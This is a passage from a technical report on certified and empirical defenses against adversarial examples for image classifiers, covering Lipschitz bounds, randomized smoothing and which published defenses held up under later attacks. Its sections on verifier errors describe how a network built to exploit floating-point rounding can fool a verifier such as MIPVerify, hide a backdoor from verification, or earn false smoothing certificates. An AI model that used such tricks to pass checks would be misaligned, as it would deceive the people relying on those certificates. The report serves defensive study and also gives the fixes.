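The ℓ2 percentages are far higher than the ℓ∞ ones, but they are for much smaller budgets. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, whereas an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 is about 0.14. A certificate at that ℓ2 budget therefore covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.65/255, which is less than one pixel level. BRONet has 70.6% certified accuracy at ℓ2 36/255, but only 21.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. The IBP network in the same comparison has 35.4% accuracy under that attack, despite its lower clean accuracy (48.9% against BRONet's 81.6%).

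Lipschitz bounds also don't yet extend well to transformers. Standard attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, so Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained vision transformers have no certified counterpart.

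### When a certificate is wrong

A certificate is a theorem about exact arithmetic, but the program that produces it can be wrong. While writing a certifier in Dafny, a language that lets a computer check a program against its specification, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration described by Brau and colleagues, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though the model had many adversarial examples within that distance.

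Another error comes from estimating L with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix to find the most the matrix can stretch a vector. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. If the true L is 1.25 and the estimate is 1, an image with a true radius of 0.20 gets a radius of 0.25. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches the true value from above, so stopping early makes the radius too small instead, and the certificate still holds.

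Rounding can cause much larger errors. Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the usual 64-bit format, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the first addition rounds away the 2020. Doing the subtraction first gives 2020. A verifier and the network it checks may add the same numbers in different orders and get different answers.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited this against MIPVerify, a leading complete verifier. They designed small networks whose real behaviour differed completely from what the verifier computed. MIPVerify wrongly reported that the simplest of these networks had no adversarial examples, at every setting they tried and with all three optimisation programs it could run on. The researchers also showed that someone could use this to hide a backdoor in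 an ordinary network without verification detecting it.

This attack requires a network built to deceive the verifier, so it is a small worry for designers who certify networks they trained themselves. It matters more to a regulator or customer who has to rely on a certificate for someone else's network. Zombori and colleagues found that very small changes to the weights defeat their attack, but they expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

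The general fix is sound arithmetic, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the calculation above, the next 64-bit number above 10²⁰ is 16,384 higher, so the sum lies between 10²⁰ and 10²⁰ + 16,384, and the result after the subtraction lies between 0 and 16,384. That range is very wide but contains the right answer, so a verifier working this way would return "unknown" where MIPVerify returned a false proof. With ordinary weights, the extra width is tiny and should prevent few certificates.

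The verifier must also account for rounding in the deployed network, which can differ between machines and software libraries. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) argues that a verifier that does not model floating-point arithmetic correctly or conservatively gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks. It suggests using quantized networks instead, because they use a small set of whole-number values and can avoid floating-point rounding. The problem remains in newer designs such as LipNeXt, which trains in a 16-bit format to save time. Brau and colleagues note that the validity of its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

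Attacks are still useful for checking the verifier. If an image has both a certificate and an adversarial example within the certified budget, the software contains an error. Checking each image separately is best, because total accuracy under attack can exceed certified accuracy even when a few certificates are false. A carefully hidden backdoor could still go undetected by both the verifier and the attack.

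## Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a network without analysing its weights. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary network on them, and returns the most common answer. A slight change to the image barely changes the collection of noisy copies and so cannot change the vote by much.

If f is the ordinary network, which researchers call the base classifier, the smoothed classifier g is

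g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise η is Gaussian, so every value in the image gets its own random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 already makes a picture look very grainy. An ImageNet photograph has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so this noise has an ℓ2 length of about 97, while the attacks it guards against have lengths of about 0.5. The base classifier has to classify images with this much noise, so designers usually train it on noisy images.

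Attacks in the 2018 audit broke the randomized defenses by averaging over their randomness. The same method does not defeat randomized smoothing, because smoothing's guarantee applies to the average.

### The theorem

Lecuyer and colleagues proposed smoothing as a provable defense and used it to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet. They derived their guarantee from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output can depend on any small part of its input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the best possible bound for Gaussian noise. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same under every change with an ℓ2 length below

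R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. For the same probabilities, the bound of Lecuyer and colleagues gives a radius of about 0.20.

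The proof works by finding the worst base classifier that fits the observed votes. Suppose there are two classes, the base classifier is right on 90% of the noisy copies of an image, and an attacker shifts the image by δ. In the worst case, the other 10% lie farthest in the direction of δ, where the shift makes noisy copies more common. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with the right answer on the near side and the wrong one beyond it.

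To keep 90% of the copies on the near side, this boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. A shift of 0.3 moves the centre of the noise to within 0.34 of the boundary, which leaves 75% of the votes correct. A shift of 0.64 puts the centre on the boundary, and the vote is tied. In general, the share of correct votes after the shift is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

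which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This is a kind of Lipschitz certificate. After Φ⁻¹ converts the vote shares into standard deviations, they change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, for any base classifier. The added noise guarantees this limit, whereas designers of Lipschitz-constrained networks have to build it into every layer.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone. For any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares would give a smoothed classifier that changes its answer. A particular network may still be robust well beyond R. In their one-dimensional example, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere, but the certified radius at one point can be made arbitrarily small.

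### Voting, abstaining and the cost

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues certified an image as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. Assume that all the remaining probability belongs to a single rival.
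4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes go to the candidate, the lower bound on its probability is 0.897. At σ = 0.5 this gives a radius of 0.63, only 0.01 less than the observed share of 0.9 would give.

Sampling matters more when the vote is nearly unanimous. Even 100,000 votes out of 100,000 prove only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.8σ. The cap is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Raising it to 5σ would take about 24 million votes per image, so in practice larger radii require more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. (A summary table in the 2019 paper attributes a result at radius 2 to σ = 0.5, which this cap rules out. The detailed results give σ = 1.)

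Certifying one image on a single graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Predicting a class without certifying it can be done with far fewer votes, and an ImageNet prediction with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds. The program abstains if the two leading classes are too close to tell with confidence which is ahead. With 100 votes, it abstained on 12% of images and classified 65% correctly. These figures were 4% and 68% with 1,000 votes, and 1% and 69% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 votes were on images that the smoothed classifier would have got wrong.

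An attacker can make a smoothed classifier abstain inside the certified radius. In the example with a radius of 0.64, a shift of 0.6 may leave the right class with only 53% of the votes. The ideal smoothed classifier still gives the right answer, but a program that takes 100 votes will usually abstain because the margin is too small. A designer who can't accept abstentions has to certify a smaller radius, within which the right class keeps a clear lead.

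Each certificate also has a probability of up to 0.001 of being false, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects certified accuracy for this. It lowers their main ImageNet result, 49% on 500 images, to about 48%. The choice of 500 images adds more uncertainty, with a standard error of about two points.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

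These are certified accuracies at different ℓ2 radii. Each figure is for the noise level that did best at that radius, so the figures in a row can come from different models.

| Method | Year | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.5 | ImageNet, 3.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 2019 | 49% | 29% | 12% | 43% | 22% |
| SmoothAdv | 2019 | 56% | 37% | 20% | 58% | 38% |
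| Denoised smoothing | 2020 | 33% | 6% | – | 41% | 19% |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing | 2022 | 71.1% | 38.1% | 13.1% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| The same, with training on adversarial noise | 2025 | 74% | 56% | 29% | 62.8% | 46.6% |

The first row is from Cohen and colleagues. Noise also reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Their ImageNet model was 67% accurate at σ = 0.25, the best setting for a radius of 0.5, but only 44% accurate at σ = 1, the best setting for a radius of 3.

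*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used adversarial training, in which the base classifier was trained on attacked images with noise added. The method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. This requires the right loss. An earlier attack that averaged the loss over noisy copies of the image worked poorly.

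Suppose an input has two noisy copies, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.001 on the other. Reducing 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the average loss by 1.15, although the network already gets that copy wrong. Reducing 0.9 to 0.4 raises it by only 0.41, although this could change a vote. SmoothAdv averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so its loss rises by 0.001 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. The attack therefore concentrates on copies whose votes it could change.

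The program certifies the finished model by counting votes, so a weak attack during training would only have lowered the certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates than training against attacks on the smoothed classifier.

**Denoising.** The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the base classifier can be a denoiser followed by a network that was never trained on noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this way to certify a pretrained classifier without retraining it. Accuracy was low because the denoisers were poor.

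*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise of every strength, which is the denoiser's task. The paper combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier, without training either further, and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 from the previous best of 57% to 71.1%. Accuracy on unaltered images was 82.8%, about six points below the classifier's accuracy without added noise.

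The defense runs the diffusion model once per noisy copy. Running the usual many small steps gave sharper images but lower accuracy, because the model added details that weren't in the original. Training on every noise level also helped at each individual level. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a classifier was 60.1% accurate on images cleaned by a denoiser trained only for that level, and 72.3% accurate when a standard diffusion model, which is trained on all levels, cleaned them.

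Unlike DiffPure, whose claimed robustness dropped under a better attack, diffusion-denoised smoothing has a certificate, so its 71.1% is a lower bound.

The method does less well at large radii, certifying 13.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 3.0, compared with 20% for SmoothAdv. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model adds content that wasn't in the image when the noise is very strong. Their small sample size probably contributes too. With σ = 1 and 10,000 votes, an image gets a radius of 3 only if at most three votes go to other classes. With the 100,000 votes that Cohen and colleagues used, about 100 could go to other classes.

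The computing time is also much longer. The diffusion model and classifier together took 1.5 seconds per ImageNet image, so 10,000 votes would take about four hours on one GPU. CIFAR-10 images are far smaller, and 100,000 votes take about two minutes.

A denoised image equals the original plus a multiple of the denoiser's error in estimating the noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searches for noise that makes this error especially harmful to the classifier, and trains the classifier on the resulting images. It reports certified accuracy on ImageNet of 74% at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5.

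They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so each percentage has a standard error of four to five points, and their 74% is not clearly better than the 71.1% from 2022. The improvement from 38.1% to 56% at a radius of 1.5 is too large to be chance, but the adversarial search accounts for less than half of it. Training the classifier on ordinary denoised images already gave 49% in their comparison. On CIFAR-10, their method does better at a radius of 1.0 but worse at 0.5, where Carlini and colleagues had used a larger classifier.

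*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the certificate to multi-step denoising. On 250 ImageNet images, at noise levels from 1 to 2, one version had the highest clean accuracy of the methods compared. Taking more votes per prediction raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

Smoothing is far ahead of deterministic ℓ2 certificates on large images. LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, whereas diffusion-denoised smoothing reached 54.3% in 2022. Smoothing also works with transformers, such as the ImageNet classifier used to reach 54.3%. However, LipNeXt certifies an image in a single pass, with no failure probability from sampling.

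### Certificates for wrong labels

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered images so that a smoothed classifier misclassified them and still certified its answer. Their Shadow Attack penalises changes that people would notice, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and shifts in colour, but puts no limit on the ℓ2 length of the change. The result looks like soft shading over the picture. To get a certificate, the attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, averaged over hundreds of noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier assigns nearly all of them to that class.

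The less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every image it was tried on, excluding those where the classifier abstained. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.47 for natural images and 0.65 for attacked ones. The paper claims that attacked images got larger radii on average in every setting, but its ImageNet figures contradict this. At σ = 0.5, the averages were 0.61 for natural images and 0.38 for attacked ones. The attacked images' average may be lower partly because the attack tried only ten target classes on ImageNet.

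This is all consistent with the theorem, because a certificate covers the area around the image that the classifier received. If that image is the attacked one, the certificate guarantees that every image within 0.65 of it gets the same wrong label. The original image gets a different label, so it must be more than 0.65 away.

The two certified regions cannot overlap, since they have different labels. If the original has a radius of 0.47 and the attacked image 0.65, the two images are at least 1.12 apart. That is well outside either certificate, yet an attacker can cover this distance on CIFAR-10 by changing every pixel value by about 5 levels out of 255. People would hardly notice such a change, especially if it varies smoothly across the picture.

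Smoothing still passes the test for survival, because the attack exceeds the claimed ℓ2 budget. But the attack shows that when an image comes from an untrusted source, a large certified radius is not evidence that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the image. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificates remain technically correct. They also applied the same idea to CROWN-IBP, so the problem isn't specific to smoothing.

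Certificates can even help an attacker. No adversarial example can exist within the certified radius, so the attacker can skip that region when searching. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information. The attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%.

### Rounding errors in the noise

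Smoothing largely avoids the problem of rounding errors, which can invalidate deterministic certificates. Its certificates are based on counts of the network's actual outputs, which include the effects of rounding, and the theorem holds for any base classifier. The same program has to run during certification and in use.

The weak point is the addition of the noise, which the theorem assumes is done with exact real numbers. With real numbers, every noisy image that can arise from the original can also arise from the attacked version. Floating-point addition doesn't guarantee this, because floating-point numbers are more finely spaced near zero.

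For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. A black pixel has the value 0, so adding noise of 0.0132 gives 0.0132. A grey pixel has the value 0.5, so getting nearly the same result takes noise of about −0.487. The computer can store that noise only to the nearest thousandth, so the sum is 0.013. A noisy value near zero with a nonzero fourth decimal place can therefore come only from the black pixel.

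Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the later ones. An image has thousands of values, and some of the noisy ones usually land close to zero. Someone could therefore build a base classifier that uses the last digits to identify which image the noise was added to, then returns one class almost every time for the original and another for a nearby image. The program would issue a large but false certificate. An ordinary network is unlikely to depend on such digits, so the main danger, as with the attack on MIPVerify, is certifying a network that someone else designed to deceive.

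The program can fix this by rounding the noise to whole pixel levels. Pixel values are whole numbers, so it can then add the noise to the image exactly. The result is the same as adding exact noise and then rounding the noisy image. That rounding can be treated as part of the base classifier, and the certificate still holds because the theorem holds for any base classifier. The program must still draw each whole number with the right probability, but it can bound any remaining error and subtract that bound from the vote share before computing the radius. Rounding loses little precision, since σ = 0.25 corresponds to about 64 levels.

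### Why ℓ∞ radii shrink in high dimension

An ℓ∞ attacker may change each of an image's d values by up to r, for a total ℓ2 change of up to r√d. An ℓ2 certificate with radius R therefore covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d. On CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.3/255. On ImageNet, where √d is about 388, the same ℓ2 radius guarantees only about 0.33/255.

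Randomized smoothing is still competitive at 2/255, the smaller of the usual ℓ∞ budgets. Diffusion-denoised smoothing certifies 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and therefore at least 65.5% at that ℓ∞ budget. The best deterministic method in the previous section certifies 65.08% at the same budget, but its clean accuracy is 79.21%, compared with 91.2% for smoothing. The comparison slightly favors smoothing because its classifier was trained on a much larger set of photographs. A version trained only on CIFAR-10 certifies 63.8%.

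Smoothing falls behind at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified about 25% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, whereas SortNet certifies 40.39% at 8/255. On ImageNet, 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 votes would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise much in such noisy images.

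Cohen and colleagues hoped that other noise distributions might suit other kinds of change. For ℓ∞, though, a short argument shows that no distribution can escape the factor of √d:

1. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ on each value and is independent across values. The average of all d noisy values then has a standard deviation of only σ/√d.
2. An attacker who raises every value by r raises this average by r.
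3. If r is more than 4σ/√d, a base classifier that looks only at the average can give one class at least 90% of the votes on the original and less than half on the attacked image. This follows from a standard inequality that holds for noise of any shape.
4. The certificate uses only the vote shares, so it has to allow for this base classifier. With 90% of the votes, no ℓ∞ radius above 4σ/√d is possible.

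Correlating the noise between pixels doesn't help, because the attacker can raise some values and lower others. Averaged over all such patterns, the noise in the corresponding weighted average is as small as in step 1, so at least one pattern works for the attacker. For Gaussian noise, the exact limit with 90% of the votes is 1.28σ/√d, so a better distribution could raise it by a factor of about three at most. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the general limit is 1.3 levels.

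Higher resolution allows more noise, which partly offsets this. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's width and height lets a classifier tolerate twice the noise, because it can average each block of four pixels to recover the smaller image. The ℓ2 radius and √d both double, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

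## Which features separate the survivors

The table compares each defense's claimed accuracy under attack with the lowest accuracy anyone has since measured within the same threat model. The last column shows whether the designers trained the model on worst-case inputs or proved something about how it handles them.

| Defense | Dataset | Norm and eps | Claimed | Later | Worst-case training or proof |
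|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 45.8% | 44.04% | training |
| PGD training | MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 89.3% | 88.00% | training |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 56.43% | 53.08% | training |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% | training, in part |
| CROWN-IBP | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 32.24%, certified | 32.64% | proof |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing | ImageNet | ℓ2 0.5 | 71.1%, certified | – | proof |
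| Mixup inference | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% | in the base model only |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 55% | 37% | training, on the wrong quantity |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | about 71% | about 47% | none |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 52.8% | 26.3% | training, with a weak attack |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% | none |
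| Defense-GAN | MNIST | ℓ2 0.005 | over 95% | 55% | none |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% | training, with a weak attack |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | training, with a weak attack |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | none |
| Ensemble diversity | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | none |
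| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | none |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | ℓ2 0.01 | over 60% | 0% | none |

The ℓ2 budgets for Defense-GAN and input transformations are averages per pixel. In their 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues broke three defenses that this report has not yet described. Mixup inference blends the image with other images and averages the network's predictions. Ensemble diversity trains several networks to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes. The error-correcting defense trains each of its networks on a different yes-or-no question about the class.

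The survivors in the table lost at most 3.4 points, while the failures lost at least 13. A feature that explains this gap should appear in every survivor if it is necessary for survival, and in no failure if it is sufficient.

### Precise threat models and open code

All twelve failed defenses in the table came with a stated norm and budget, and the attacks by Athalye et al. and Tramèr et al. stayed within those limits. A precise threat model is therefore not enough to make a defense robust, or even to make its claim plausible. One defense in the 2020 study, based on a Fourier transform, had a claimed accuracy of over 75% on MNIST when an attacker may change 55 pixels by any amount, although earlier work had shown that changing 25 is enough to make people read a different digit. Tramèr et al. fooled the defense with a median change of 14.8 pixels, about as many as it takes to fool an undefended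 network.

A precise threat model is necessary almost by definition, since the test for survival requires one. PGD training and certification also depend on it, because PGD training needs a definite set of changes to search and a certificate needs a definite region to cover. But a designer can also specify a threat model and then build a defense that doesn't use it.

Open code separates survivors from failures even less well. When Athalye and colleagues wrote their audit, four of the nine defenses had complete public code: PGD training, LID, input transformations and random resizing. Of these, only PGD training survived. In the 2020 study, all thirteen defenses failed, though their code was either public or supplied on request. In total, one of the 17 defenses with available code survived. Cascade adversarial training survived without complete public code, so open code isn't necessary for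 survival either.

Open code mainly helps people discover failures sooner. Tramèr and colleagues found the weakness of the error-correcting defense by reading its code, which applied a logarithm, an exponential and another logarithm in succession and so lost the gradient to rounding. The designers' own results already included a warning sign, nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square. They presented the accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking.

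### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

PGD training lowered clean accuracy, and certified training lowered it much further. Perhaps a defense survives because its designers accepted such a loss, while the defenses that failed were presented as adding robustness without any loss of accuracy.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known argument that the loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their data, like those in Tramèr and Boneh's later construction, have one strong feature and many weak ones. For example, the strong feature might be +1 or −1 and match the label 95% of the time, while each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.03 in the label's direction, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The sum of the weak features then averages 300 in the label's direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier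 that adds them up is right about 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift the average of every weak feature from 0.03 towards the label to 0.03 away from it. This limits what any accurate classifier can do:

1. Suppose a classifier has 99% clean accuracy, so it errs on 1% of inputs.
2. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. Even if all the errors fall there, the classifier gets four fifths of those inputs right, by siding with the weak features.
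3. After the attack, an input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an ordinary input of the other class with a wrong one. The classifier again sides with the weak features at least four times out of five, and now they are wrong.
4. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. Spreading the errors differently only lowers this figure.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1. Switching to it lowers clean accuracy by four points and raises robust accuracy by 76 points.

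The robustness here comes from ignoring features that the attacker can reverse, and the loss of accuracy is a side effect. A classifier that added up only 1,000 of the weak features would lose much more accuracy, falling to about 83% on clean inputs, and would still be wrong about 83% of the time under attack.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies to real images only if they resemble this construction. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the standard image datasets do not. They found that the distance between differently labelled images in four datasets was more than twice the usual budgets. The boxes around images of different classes therefore don't overlap, so a classifier exists that labels every point in every box correctly, making it both accurate and robust on these images. Training might never find that classifier,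 though, and it may not do as well on new images.

Humans reached an estimated 90% robust accuracy in Bartoldson and colleagues' test, well above any network, and they also classify the unaltered images easily. The images therefore don't fully explain why networks lose so much accuracy on unaltered images when they gain robustness.

More data also reduces the loss of clean accuracy. Adding generated images to the training data raised both the clean and the robust accuracy of Wu and colleagues' vision transformer by about 17 points. The network may well have started far below the limit on both, in which case they could rise together even if they conflict at higher accuracies. The ten highest-scoring models on RobustBench still average about six points less clean accuracy than the best ordinary classifier.

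The leaderboard's history is also evidence against the idea that defenses survive because they sacrifice clean accuracy. Between 2017 and 2024, its leading models improved in both robust and clean accuracy. Within one method, designers can usually trade clean accuracy for robustness by raising β in TRADES or adding more noise in randomized smoothing. Across methods, the relationship nearly reverses. For example, CROWN-IBP has much lower clean and robust accuracy than the best adversarially trained networks.

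Some failed defenses also required a lot of computing time. DiffPure needs many passes through a diffusion model for each image. One version of ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, takes about a second to do this for each image. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that adversarial training of that version would take about ten years on one processor, so they tested it without adversarial training, and its accuracy fell to 13%.

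The closest comparison is between randomized smoothing and the detector from "The Odds are Odd". Both run a network on many noisy copies of an image, and the detector can use thousands. It rejects an image if noise changes the network's scores in an unusual way, because adversarial examples from existing attacks had this property. "The Odds are Odd" reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that avoided this property. It fooled the classifier every time, and the detector never caught it. Smoothing has the network classify each noisy copy and takes the most common answer, and a theorem limits how far any permitted change to the image can shift that vote.

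Practical drawbacks matter more to whether anyone uses a surviving defense. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, agree that adversarial training still holds up against attack, but say it scales poorly to large models, does not transfer between threat models and still lowers clean accuracy. They add that the certified radii from randomized smoothing are typically smaller than changes people can't see. In their view, no defense yet combines proofs, scalability and practical robustness well enough for deployed systems. In their experiments, PGD attacks made on public image encoders still fooled several leading commercial models.

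### Modest claims and careful testing

Survival is defined by comparing a claim with a later measurement, so a defense can survive either because it makes the model more robust or because its designer accurately measured the model's lack of robustness. Even an undefended network would survive if its designer claimed 0% robustness. Cascade adversarial training survived mainly through accurate measurement, with a claim of 16% and a later result of 15%.

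Low reported accuracy under attack is neither sufficient nor necessary for a defense to survive adaptive evaluation. Without adversarial training, k-Winners-Take-All had a reported accuracy of only 13.1%, which fell to 0%. EMPIR, an ensemble of networks that store their numbers with different precision, had a reported accuracy of 13.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 1.5% at less than a third of that budget. The TRADES model's reported accuracy was high and held up.

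A claim is more suspicious when it exceeds what adversarial training achieves at the time and nothing in the method explains why. Ensemble diversity never trains on attacked images, yet its designers reported 30.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.02, against 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model. This was one reason Tramèr and colleagues looked for a problem in the evaluation. The original attacks ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy at a budget of 0.01 from 48% to 26%, using 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeated attempts with a second kind of attack reduced it to zero.

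Good testing would have prevented most of the false claims. Athalye and colleagues noted that Mądry and colleagues had checked for every sign of gradient masking on the audit's list. The audit also recommends running a final adaptive attack after the last change to a defense. If designers adjust a defense until their own attack fails, that failure is no longer an independent test. Researchers keep test data separate from training data for the same reason.

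Asymmetrical adversarial training shows the limits of careful testing. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because its designers "seemed to have done everything right", and expected it to resist attack. The defense uses ten adversarially trained detectors, one for each class in CIFAR-10. In one version, the system assigns an image to the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The detectors are ordinary networks with no component that would hide gradients. The designers tested them separately and then attacked the whole system.

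That attack raised the highest score among the wrong detectors, but the correct detector's score could rise with it, leaving the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and tried to make its detector score higher than all the others. With the threshold set to reject 5% of unaltered images, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. The accuracy of a second version of the defense, which used the detectors to check an ordinary classifier, fell from 30% to 11%.

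### Lowering the worst case or hiding it

The remaining explanation is that surviving defenses lower the worst-case loss, so that even the worst permitted input does little harm. A defense that only makes harmful inputs harder to find will seem robust until someone searches better.

Every surviving defense in the table reduces the worst-case loss, either through training or with a provable bound. Thermometer encoding, random resizing and PixelDefend all make adversarial examples harder to find, though PixelDefend was intended to remove the adversarial perturbation.

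Adversarial training alone does not explain which defenses survived, because several that failed also used it. Mądry and colleagues' single-step version misclassified every image under PGD. The thermometer, k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net defenses all trained on attacks that their added components had weakened, so training lowered the loss on inputs that were far from the worst case. k-Winners-Take-All lost nearly all its robustness, including what adversarial training alone would have given it.

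Asymmetrical adversarial training failed for a different reason. For a picture of a cat, it trained the other nine detectors to keep their scores low under attack, but it trained the cat detector only on the unaltered picture, so nothing kept that detector's score high under attack. Suppose the cat detector scores 3 on the original and the dog detector scores −2. If an attack lowers the cat score to −1 and raises the dog score to −0.5, the system answers "dog" even though the dog score is still low, provided −0.5 is above the rejection threshold. Tramèr and colleagues suggested training all ten detectors on each attacked image.

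The condition therefore needs to be stricter. Designers must reduce the loss that determines the finished system's answer, and any search they rely on must still work on that system. This condition could become circular, because any failure can be blamed on a weak search afterwards, but designers can check much of it beforehand. They can leave out components that remove or randomize gradients, compare the training attack with different kinds of attack, and run the planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues. A proof avoids the problem altogether, since a poor bound can only understate robustness.

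The accuracy that failed defenses retained under attack supports the same explanation. Mixup inference still had 43.9% accuracy after the attack, but its adversarially trained base model had 42.5% without the mixing. Similarly, MeanSparse's score held up fairly well only because the underlying network was already robust.

DiffPure's robustness is harder to explain. Its designers neither trained it on attacks nor proved it robust, but it still had about 47% accuracy under a strong attack, where an undefended network would have almost none. The noise it adds probably reduces the effect of small changes to the input, much as in randomized smoothing. Tramèr and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in ME-Net. When they removed ME-Net's reconstruction step, a network trained in the ordinary way on masked and rebuilt images kept at least 10% accuracy against every attack they tried. Some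 robustness can evidently come from sources other than training on attacks or provable guarantees, but both defenses were less robust than originally claimed.

### The bias of choosing survivors afterwards

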